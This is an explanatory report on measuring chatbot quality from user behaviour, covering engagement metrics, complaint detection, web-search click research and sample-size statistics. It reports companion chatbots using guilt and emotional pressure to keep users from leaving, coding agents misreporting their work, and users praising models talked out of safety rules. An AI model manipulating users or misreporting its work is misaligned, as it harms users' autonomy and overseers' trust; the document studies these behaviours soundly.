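| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user's reply is positive, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| The user's reply is joyful, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies to keep the user talking gave the worst result. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the ordinary ones, and more of the chosen replies were controversial, unfriendly or off topic. Pang and colleagues suggest that they provoked users into answering again. Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to draw long answers from users by the largest margin, but these replies were also less friendly than the ordinary ones, perhaps because angry users can also write long messages.

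Aiming for joy halved the controversial replies, but a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious talk about injustice. Picking the best of 20 replies optimizes more strongly than most updates would, so these results don't predict how large the effects of an update would be. Still, they give a company good reason to read some of the conversations before treating a higher reply rate as an improvement.

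### Messages after goodbye

When a conversation continues after the user says goodbye, the extra messages are hard to count as a sign of satisfaction. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied this moment in apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In its records from three chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell.

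They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none.

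De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. On average, people sent 0.23 further messages after the polite goodbye, 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and between 0.93 and 1.59 after the other four manipulative replies. But about three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

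Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious and kept them chatting longer than a neutral farewell did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The participants were paid and the chatbot was unfamiliar to them, so the numbers may differ for someone attached to a companion chatbot they have used for many months.

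If an update introduced such replies, messages per conversation would go up, and the company might mistake this for an improvement. Retention data might not reveal the mistake. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after "one more thing", the reply that had prolonged conversations most, a score statistically indistinguishable from that of the neutral farewell.

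## Complaints and praise written in the conversation

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with the last answer. Someone whose spreadsheet formula fails may write "that gives me an error" to get a working formula, without meaning to rate the answer. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the turns that Google's programmers took with their assistant, compared with thumbs ratings on 0.6%. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, probably because users can get a better answer by correcting the assistant but not by thanking it.

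Unlike reports sent through a feedback command, complaints and praise written in the conversation are mixed in with ordinary requests, so the company has to find them. Users can only give such feedback from their second message onward. A third of the conversations in Google's data consisted of a single message, so they could not contain any.

### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted written feedback into five categories, four of them negative. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, which contained 101 pieces of feedback.

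| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Error with correction | Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included, or doubts it | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
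| Positive feedback | Thanks the chatbot or confirms the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one case. The boundaries are debatable, especially for clarification, which counts as negative even though it suggests that the answer was on the right track. A second person labelled 68 of the conversations again. The two agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

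Earlier work included a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. The researchers left it out because such messages contain no feedback to extract. These users look the same as satisfied ones in a complaint rate.

### Finding the complaints automatically

The cheapest way to detect complaints is to search prompts for words on a list. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code, accidentally leaked by Anthropic on 31 March 2026, that appears to scan users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". A developer quoted by Futurism found that the code logs the message as negative without changing what the assistant does. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, thinks it is a way to check whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Kim also points out that matching words costs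 practically nothing, while running a language model over every prompt would be expensive. But a word list misses polite corrections such as "no, I meant the other column", and it may count swearing about a colleague's code as a complaint about the assistant.

Nam and colleagues instead had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. It often treated pasted error messages as complaints, so they added a step that separated the user's own words from the error log, and only the user's words were rated. They checked 50 messages per category by hand and found that the labels were right for 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones.

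The neutral figure matters most because about three quarters of turns were labelled neutral. If a quarter of those really expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model missed more than twice as many such messages as it found. Nam and colleagues recommend the method more as a filter for finding conversations worth reading than as a comprehensive metric.

Sentiment is also only a rough guide to whether the user is objecting. *SWE-WhatIf* instructs its labelling model to consider what the user wrote and what the coding agent had just done, and not to rely on tone alone. A calm question about a case that the agent's code doesn't cover counts as a correction. Requests for the next step after finished work and answers to the agent's questions don't count.

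To sort feedback into the five categories, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open-weight model Mixtral a whole conversation, with a description and example of each category. They asked it to copy out any feedback and name the category. A script then discarded any passage that didn't appear in the user's messages, in case the model had made it up.

Mixtral returned 134 passages from the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of them matched the human labels, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of the real feedback that it found, was about 58%. It never confused praise with complaints. Some of its errors were arguable. For example, one user asked how the chatbot worked, received a general answer and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

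Mixtral's results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When told to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction without being given the categories, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. Asking it how confident it was didn't help either, since it gave the top score to over 96% of the passages it found.

### A harder test of the labels

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, built a more demanding test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five of the conversations came from LMSYS, where many people were trying out and comparing models, and 34 came from WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Two of the researchers labelled the same subset, about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether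 a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of categories.

They then gave GPT-4o-mini a new prompt with worked examples. On short excerpts that ended in feedback, its precision was 100% and its recall was 69%. The perfect precision isn't very impressive, because the excerpts offered few chances for a false alarm. On whole conversations, which a company would have to label in practice, precision fell to 61% and recall to 36%.

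The model did worse in a separate test where it chose between positive, negative and no feedback. It was right about only 30% of the messages it labelled negative and 26% of those it labelled positive. But the results imply that feedback made up about two thirds of the messages in one test and a quarter in the other, though both used the same conversations. The tests must have counted messages differently, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Both tests still indicate that the model makes many mistakes on long conversations.

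### What users praise

Liu and colleagues also found that praise was rare and that users didn't always give it for good behaviour. From each collection, they compared 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. An automated toxicity score was slightly higher for the requests that led to praise. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and praised it to encourage more harmful answers.

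The difference in toxicity was small, and in WildChat the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for good answers to difficult, specific questions. But when few messages contain praise, a small group of jailbreakers can noticeably affect the total, so an update that makes a chatbot easier to jailbreak could raise the praise rate.

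Complaints had little to do with refusals. The models refused fewer than 3% of requests in every group, and about as often before complaints as before other messages.

### Is the feedback useful or just noisy?

Liu and colleagues next tested whether complaints help to improve answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer that users had complained about twice, once using only the original request and once using the complaint as well. A reward model compared the two versions. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, it preferred the version written with the complaint only 48% of the time for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat.

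Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on each kind of rewrite from each collection, making four comparisons. Use of the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, in three of the comparisons, but lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, in all four. The researchers concluded that such feedback is good for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

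Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the fault lies in the automated comparison. They used synthetic and real data. For the synthetic data, they took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts and had another model insert errors and write a short complaint about each one. For example, it changed a database command that deleted inactive users into one that deleted all users. For the real data, they extracted 1,000 complaints from public chat collections.

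Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then rewrote each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each rewrite against the complaint to see whether the problem had been fixed. In a separate task, it compared the two rewrites without seeing the complaint and chose the better one. The last column of the table covers only cases where the rewrite that used the complaint fixed the problem and the other one didn't.

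| Data and rewriting model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Synthetic, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Synthetic, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |

Complaints helped both models, but the judge often preferred an answer that still contained the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is partly because the judge has trouble detecting errors that a similarly capable model couldn't find unaided. On the synthetic data, the judge did much better with errors that only the small model had missed. They also found that rewrites made without a complaint changed style more and substance less, and that the judge seemed to favor the stylistic changes.

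The results on real data are less reliable than they look. When people checked a sample of the decisions about whether a problem had been fixed, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the synthetic data but only 0.24 for the real data. The judge's 34% and 54% depend on those decisions, because they determine which answer should have won. The test also favours the rewrites that used the complaint, since it measures whether they did what the user requested in it. The synthetic data is better evidence because the researchers knew what the error was. It supports the claim that automated judges overlook some real fixes, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

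This is a reason for a company looking for regressions not to dismiss complaints just because an automated judge detects no problem. The judge may have missed the fault that the users found.

Complaints can help developers repair answers even if their number is a poor measure of average quality. A developer needs only one complaint that identifies a problem, even if ten other users met the same problem and said nothing. But comparing two versions of a chatbot by the number of complaints works only if users' complaining habits stay the same, and comparisons of thumbs ratings have a similar limitation. Neither side of the dispute tested whether complaining habits stayed the same.

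Many complaints are also specific to one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Before their experiment, they had a model remove complaints that wouldn't improve the answer for other people asking the same question, which left 47.9% of them. The removed complaints could help the chatbot serve that user, but they are weak evidence that its answers have got worse.

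### Complaint rates before and after an update

Complaints become more common when something goes wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined cases in which agents had misreported their work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of 849 messages from these cases and in 18% of 849 messages from a comparison sample. The first figure was still 31% without the messages in which users first challenged the agent. Some complaints included test results, such as "still failing in CI" (the code had failed its automated checks).

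The faults in Claude Code that Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 also provide some evidence. Longport reports that in usage logs analysed by Stella Laurenzo, the share of prompts with negative sentiment rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. This is a second-hand account of one set of logs, so it can't show how complaints changed across all users.

Over longer periods, complaints can increase even as chatbots improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) compared LMSYS with conversations from a 2019 chatbot. Annotators had found 48 errors in the older sample, but it had only 11 pieces of negative feedback per 100 conversations, compared with about 41 in LMSYS. The users and settings differed, but the researchers suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

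Users also change how they write in response to a chatbot's faults. The 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* described repeating a request, splitting a task into smaller steps, writing a very detailed prompt at the start, or giving up. Users who have learned to write detailed prompts may complain less about a model that is no better than before, and those who have given up don't complain at all. If an update makes the chatbot ask more clarifying questions, as Cursor's Composer once learned to do, users will send more messages that only answer them. The share of messages containing a complaint can then fall even if the number of complaints stays the same.

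Changes in labelling errors can also move the reported complaint rate. This rate is the share of messages that are complaints multiplied by the labeller's recall, plus the share that are not complaints multiplied by its false-alarm rate. Suppose 20% of messages are complaints, and the labeller catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reported rate is 16%. If complaints rise to 25%, the reported rate rises to 18.8%. It also rises to 18.8% with no extra complaints if the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 8.5%, perhaps because a coding agent now takes on harder jobs and users paste in more error logs. If complaints rise to 25% but users word them less directly, so that the labeller catches only 49%, the reported rate stays at 16%.

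Changing the labeller can have a larger effect than any of these. On Liu and colleagues' 109 conversations, GPT-4o-mini labelled 1.1 pieces of feedback per conversation with the 2024 prompt and 2.1 with the new one. A company that improved its labelling prompt in the same week as its chatbot could see reported complaints nearly double for that reason alone. It can avoid this by running the same labeller, with the same prompt, on conversations from both versions. The labeller may still work better on one version's conversations than on the other's, which the company can check only by having people label a sample from each.

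## What web search learned from clicks and queries

Search companies had to judge quality from user behaviour long before chatbot companies did. A search engine records each query, the results the user clicks, the time before the user returns, and the next query. Researchers in the 2000s and early 2010s worked out when clicks are a misleading sign of a page's quality and which measures are more reliable.

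### Why the first result gets the clicks

Position bias is the tendency of results near the top of a list to attract more clicks, however good they are. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) studied this bias using eye tracking in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They asked 34 Cornell students to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, starting from Google each time. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. This may be because Google put the better page first, or because the students trusted Google's order more than their own reading.

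To separate these explanations, the researchers showed a second group of 22 students Google's results in the normal order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Other people judged how promising each result's summary looked. The table combines the normal and swapped conditions and counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

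| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First result better | 34 | 2 |
| Equally good | 20 | 4 |
| Second result better | 15 | 9 |

Quality mattered, since the first result's share of these clicks fell from 94% when it was better to 63% when it was worse. But students still tended to choose the first result when the second was better, which Joachims and colleagues call "trust bias". The numbers are small, though the pattern appeared in both conditions.

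In the reversed condition, students read more summaries and clicked further down the page, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66. Clicks per search fell by only a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64, even though the results were in reverse order, so a milder fault could easily go unnoticed in a count of clicks.

The students also settled for worse results when the order was reversed. Joachims and colleagues took the clicks on the top five positions and ranked the clicked results by the judges' opinions, with 1 as the best on the page. The average rank was 2.67 in the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 in the reversed one. Users choose the best of what they see, so when the whole list gets worse, a click indicates a worse page than it did before. A company that counts every click as an endorsement therefore accepts worse results as its product declines.

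### Reading clicks as comparisons

Joachims and colleagues concluded that a click is weak evidence that a result is good, but fairly strong evidence that it is better than another result the user saw. People mostly read lists of results from the top, so someone who clicks the first, third and fifth results probably saw the second and fourth and passed over them. The third result is then probably better than the second, and the fifth better than both the second and the fourth, though all five could still be poor.

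In the first group of students, these inferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between the judges themselves. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. This matters for detecting regressions, because a measure is of little use if its meaning changes when the product gets worse. Joachims and colleagues (2007) later found that such comparisons are also reasonably accurate between results for successive wordings of a query.

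Some other comparisons were less successful. One assumed that a result clicked later was better than one clicked earlier, since the user had kept looking. It agreed with the judges of the summaries 67% of the time in the first group but 47% of the time, no better than guessing, in the second.

Another rule assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one directly below it. It seemed to be the most accurate rule in the first group, at 84.1%, but it always favoured the result that Google had placed higher. Even if users had always clicked the first result blindly, the rule would have been right 62.4% of the time, because Google's order was usually good. A signal that mostly confirms a system's existing choices can look accurate just because those choices are usually good.

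### Dwell time

Dwell time is the time a user spends on a page after clicking a search result. Someone who comes straight back has probably found nothing useful. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2005 study by Fox and others that used a specially equipped browser to compare people's behaviour with their satisfaction ratings. Users tended to be dissatisfied after short visits and satisfied after long ones, especially those over 30 seconds. Search researchers therefore often count a click as "satisfied" if the user does nothing further on the search engine for at least 30 seconds.

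But the 30-second rule can count a search as successful when the user spent that time reading the wrong page. One user in Hassan and colleagues' data searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result and stayed for 36 seconds, long enough to count as a success. The page described an accident from 2010. The user then searched for a woman's death in an accident in Greenfield and clicked a page about a different accident, which had happened the day before.

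The right threshold also depends on the person and the task. Joachims and colleagues cite earlier research where reading time indicated interest in news stories, and another study where it did not indicate whether a search result was relevant, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A reader can find opening hours on a good page in a few seconds, but spend ten minutes on a confusing page about a tax rule.

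### When leaving means success

Search engines increasingly answered questions on the results page, which made a missing click harder to interpret. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, define "good abandonment" as a search in which the results page meets the user's need, so the user has no reason to click or search again.

The three Google researchers studied 3,600 queries from a week in autumn 2008 that users had abandoned, meaning they neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The researchers first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could answer a request for the weather in New York, but not a search for free ringtones. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that an ideal page could definitely or possibly have answered.

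| | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits on good abandonment, because a page that could have answered the question may not have done so. Li and colleagues therefore checked what Google returned and found that the results clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the qualifying queries on mobile and 56% on PC. They still had to guess what each user wanted and couldn't ask whether the user had noticed the answer.

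Even so, the figures are high enough to make the raw abandonment rate misleading. If Google started showing exchange rates above the results, people who only wanted to convert dollars to pounds would stop clicking, and a company that treated abandonment as failure would record a regression. The overall rate can also change because more people search on phones. Weather queries made up 18% of the potential good abandonments on mobile in China but under 1% on PC.

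### Searching again

A user who rewords a query may be signalling that the first results were no good. Hassan and colleagues studied pairs of successive queries in a week of search logs to see when this holds. They called two queries overlapping if they shared at least one word, ignoring common words such as "the", and called a follow-up quick if it came within five minutes and slow otherwise.

They had no ratings for these searches, so they used clicks followed by at least 30 seconds without search activity as a rough sign of satisfaction. The table shows how often the first query in a pair led to such a click, relative to the average for all pairs.

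| Time until the next query | Next query shares a word | Next query shares no word |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes or less | −30% | +20% |
| More than five minutes | +40% | −1% |

A similar query was a bad sign only if it came quickly. When it came later, the first search had more long clicks than average. Hassan and colleagues give the example of people who search for "christmas crafts for kids" and later for "easy snowman christmas crafts", probably because they are still interested in the subject. A company that counted all similar queries as failures would combine the worst group in the table with the best.

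The five-minute rule has exceptions too. Someone who looks up the heights of several celebrities types similar queries in quick succession and may get the right answer each time without clicking. The rule still classifies nearly all these searches as failures.

The table is also limited because it uses long clicks to measure satisfaction, and these can mislead, as in the Greenfield case. Hassan and colleagues then used searches labelled as successful or unsuccessful. A statistical model that used only the queries and their timing identified satisfied users more accurately than models that used clicks, and a model that combined queries, timing and clicks did best.

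A successful query doesn't show whether the user completed their task. Someone who types "expedia" and reaches the travel site has found what they searched for, but the search company doesn't know whether they booked a holiday.

### Making a search engine worse on purpose

The most direct way to test whether a measure can detect a regression is to cause one. Researchers did this with the live search engine of a large online archive of scientific papers. They gave users deliberately degraded rankings and checked whether eight measures of usage reflected the difference, including the number of clicks, how often users reworded their queries and how often they abandoned the results.

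None of the eight measures reliably reflected ranking quality at the experiment's level of traffic. Some might have worked on a much larger site, but more traffic only reduces chance variation, and the measures also changed for other reasons. The original ranking produced different figures in two separate months, although the ranking itself had stayed the same.

Even with more traffic, it can still be unclear whether a measure should rise or fall when results get worse. A bad ranking can reduce clicks because nothing looks worth opening, as happened with the reversed Google results. It can also increase them because users have to open several pages to find a good one. If both happen, the average number of clicks may hardly change.

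The researchers then tried a method adapted from sensory analysis, the field that includes taste tests. A taster may struggle to give a soup the same score on different days but can easily say which of two soups is saltier. Interleaving applies this idea to search by mixing the results of two rankings into one list. The user sees an ordinary results page, and the search engine records which ranking supplied each result.

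For example, suppose the old ranking lists pages P, Q, R and S, and the new one lists R, T, P and U. In each round, the program takes the highest unused page from each ranking, and a coin toss determines which goes first. If the old ranking wins the first toss and the new one wins the second, the user sees this list:

| Position | Page | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Old ranking |
| 2 | R | New ranking |
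| 3 | T | New ranking |
| 4 | Q | Old ranking |

A click on Q counts for the old ranking, and a click on T counts for the new one. The coin tosses give both rankings the same chance of getting the better positions, so position bias evens out over many searches. Differences between users also matter less than in an A/B test, where one group may happen to contain more people who click on everything. With interleaving, such a person clicks on both rankings' results.

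The researchers tested two forms of interleaving. Both identified the better ranking accurately and consistently, using only ordinary clicks from people searching for papers.

Larger companies have also used interleaving. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) examined it with data from two major commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature, and showed that giving clicks different weights could make it even more sensitive. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments on shopping searches in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests. The interleaving results also correlated highly with the A/B results, which suggests that the two methods largely measured the same thing.

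Interleaving can only compare the rankings, however. If the new version also makes the page load slowly, every user in the experiment gets the slow page, so the delay doesn't favor either list. A company needs an ordinary A/B test to detect that kind of regression.

### The bug that raised revenue

An A/B test can also give the wrong answer if the company chooses the wrong measure. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

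The bug caused both increases. Users had to search more often to find what they wanted, and the advertisements became more attractive next to such bad results. Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search were two of its executives' main long-term goals, and the bug greatly improved both in the short term.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

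queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, because the company decides how many users see each one. Group sizes that differ much from the plan usually indicate a bug in the experiment.

The third factor, queries per session, is ambiguous. Users may issue more queries because they are struggling, or fewer because they are finding answers quickly or giving up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing queries per session only if users complete their tasks, but task completion is hard to measure.

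The remaining factor is sessions per user. It should rise when the search engine improves, because people who find what they need have a reason to come back with their next question. Bing made it a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments.

The total number of queries is a misleading measure. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.25, and some users start going elsewhere, so sessions per user fall to 9.8. The total rises by about 10%, to 22,050, even though users are working harder and coming back less. The early sign of trouble is the 2% fall in sessions per user, which can't be seen in the total.

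Such small changes are difficult to detect. Running an experiment for longer normally gives a more precise result, but Kohavi and colleagues found that this hardly helped for sessions per user. Over a month, the differences between users grew faster than the average number of sessions, which cancelled out almost all the benefit of more data. For more precision, Bing had to put more users into the experiment each day.

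A bad version can also affect users after the company withdraws it. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had not fully recovered. This is a reason to measure return visits, but it also complicates later experiments. If a company reuses the same groups of users, it may blame a new version for damage done by an old one. Kohavi and colleagues recommend randomly reassigning users for each experiment.

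They also found that a measure can rise because of how the company records it. When Bing added code that slightly delayed the opening of a result, recorded clicks went up, although users were no more inclined to click. Some browsers had been cutting off the message that reported a click as soon as the user left the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. The increase was concentrated in those browsers, which revealed the cause.

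### What carries over to chatbots

The Bing case applies to chatbots almost unchanged. Messages per user can be split the same way, into conversations per user and messages per conversation. Messages that users send to correct a model's mistakes raise the total, just as extra queries did at Bing, so a company that watches only the total could approve the worse model.

Conversations per user is a better measure, but the argument for it is weaker for chatbots than for search. The argument depends on people returning because the product met their need. That is reasonable for someone looking up train times, but a person who talks to a companion app every night may be returning out of loneliness or habit.

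Conversations are also harder to count than search sessions. A user can return to a chat after a week to continue with the same problem, and a coding agent may work for more than 30 minutes without a message from the user. Under Bing's definition, the first task would count as two sessions and the second could too. Some tasks, such as learning a language or writing a novel, have no clear end at which to judge whether they succeeded.

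Good abandonment is an even bigger problem for chatbots, because chat answers normally need no click, whereas such answers are a special case in search. Li and colleagues could judge an abandoned search by checking whether the results page contained, for example, an exchange rate. To judge an abandoned chat, a company has to determine whether the answer was correct, which can be much harder for legal advice or a long piece of code.

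The rule about quick, similar queries needs more adjustment. Successive messages in a chat often share words, and people send many of them within five minutes, so the rule would count most requests to shorten a good draft as failures. The time between messages also depends on the length of the answer, so an update that made a chatbot wordier could raise "dwell time" by giving people more to read. Two signals that are weak separately can still be informative together, as in Hassan and colleagues' table, provided that the company tests the combination on its own product.

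Comparison is the most useful idea to carry over from web search, but chatbots can't easily use interleaving. A list of links still makes sense if half of them come from another ranking, whereas a reply that alternated sentences from two models would be nonsense. A chatbot could switch models between messages, but each model would then have to build on the other's answers, and a mistake by one could make the other look bad.

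The nearest equivalent to interleaving is to show two complete answers side by side, as Google does in AI Studio. This keeps interleaving's main advantage, that the same person judges both versions on the same request. But comparing answers takes more effort than an ordinary search, and users know they are giving an opinion. They may choose the answer that looks better at a glance, while someone who clicks a search result is trying to get something done. The company also has to vary which answer comes first, in case users favour one position.

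Regenerated answers offer another comparison, because the user has seen both versions. A company should check against human judgements before relying on the assumption that the later answer is better if the user stops there, because a similar assumption about later clicks failed in Joachims and colleagues' study.

Trust bias may be more serious in a chatbot. The students who favoured Google's first result had a better one directly below it, and some chose it. A chatbot user who gets a single fluent answer has no alternative on the screen to compare it with, and the answer may contain arguments for believing it. If an update makes a chatbot more persuasive but less accurate, users may accept more of its answers and ask fewer follow-up questions, which would look like an improvement by most of the measures developed for search.

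## How large a drop must be before it shows

Thumbs ratings, retry rates and complaint rates vary by chance, even when neither the chatbot nor its users have changed. A company needs more data to tell a real decline from this variation when the decline is smaller or affects less of the traffic.

### Sampling noise

Suppose that, in the long run, 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs up. The share in any one batch will usually be a little higher or lower. The typical size of this variation, called sampling noise, is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) for a share p and n ratings. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the share will lie between 77.5% and 82.5% about 95% of the time. With 10,000 ratings, the range narrows to between 79.2% and 80.8%.

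When a company compares two versions, both figures are noisy. The number of ratings it needs in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positivity rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning the test finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the given size if there is one.

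Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 ratings in each group. If users rate 1% of responses, that is 2.6 million responses per group, and collecting them for both groups would take 51 days at 100,000 responses a day. Detecting a fall to 75% takes only about 1,100 ratings per group, or just over two days at the same rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the fall means about four times as many ratings are needed.

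Airbnb's early test of a redesigned customer-support chatbot was too small to show whether more users solved their problems without a human agent, one of the test's most important measures. In the redesign, described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model decides what to do and a smaller one writes the reply. The company hoped this would raise the "self-solve" rate. The rate was 5.1 points higher among the 1,346 users on the new version than among the 1,328 on the old one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12 points, so the redesign could have been a large improvement or a small regression.

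The same test was large enough to show a clear drop in another measure, the share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human. It fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, with a confidence interval for the change of −8.1 to −5.8 points.

With about 139,000 sessions in each group, Airbnb later measured a self-solve gain of 1.77 points for English speakers. If the true effect was the same size in the early test, that test had only about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have been just as likely to miss a fall of 1.77 points. A significant result would have required an estimate of about 7 points, four times the true effect. Small tests therefore miss most modest effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Zhao and colleagues sensibly treated the early self-solve figure as only a hint.

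### Faults that affect only some answers

Many faults affect only part of a chatbot's traffic. Suppose a fault affects 5% of answers and lowers positivity among them from 80% to 70%. If users rate these answers as often as others, overall positivity falls by only half a point. Detecting that takes about 101,000 ratings per group, or 10.1 million responses. If the company compares only the affected 5% with the same kind of traffic on the old version, it needs only about 290 ratings per group.

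The table shows how the same ten-point fall becomes harder to see in the overall figure as it affects a smaller share of traffic.

| Share of traffic affected | Fall in overall positivity | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 290 |
| 16% | 1.6 points | 10,100 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 101,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |

Engineers rarely know in advance which slice of the traffic to examine. A fault may depend on the model, the language, the app, the hardware, the length of the conversation or a combination of these. A company can check every slice, but each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five models, four apps and ten languages there are 200 slices, and about ten of them will appear to have changed even if nothing is wrong.

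The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, so each of 200 slices is tested at the 0.025% level. In the example, this raises the number of ratings needed in the affected slice from 290 to about 750, which the company would have after collecting 15,000 ratings per group overall. That is still far fewer than 101,000, so searching many slices can be worthwhile despite the stricter test.

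Slicing the ratings helps only if one of the slices matches the fault. If a fault affects answers from one set of servers and the company sorts its ratings by language, every language contains the same small share of bad answers, and the fault is as diluted as before. It is often better to choose a slice based on what changed. An engineer who alters how the chatbot resumes old conversations can check the ratings for those conversations, with no correction for multiple comparisons if the engineer chose that one slice before looking at the data. However, a bug may affect requests that the change was not supposed to touch.

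### Many ratings from one user

The formula assumes that ratings are independent of each other. Several ratings from one person usually aren't, because some people are generous and others are hard to please. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of ratings by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of ratings per user, and r measures how similar one user's ratings are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than ratings from different users) to 1 (identical). If users give five ratings each and r is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. Detecting the fall from 80% to 79% then takes about 56,300 ratings per group instead of 25,600.

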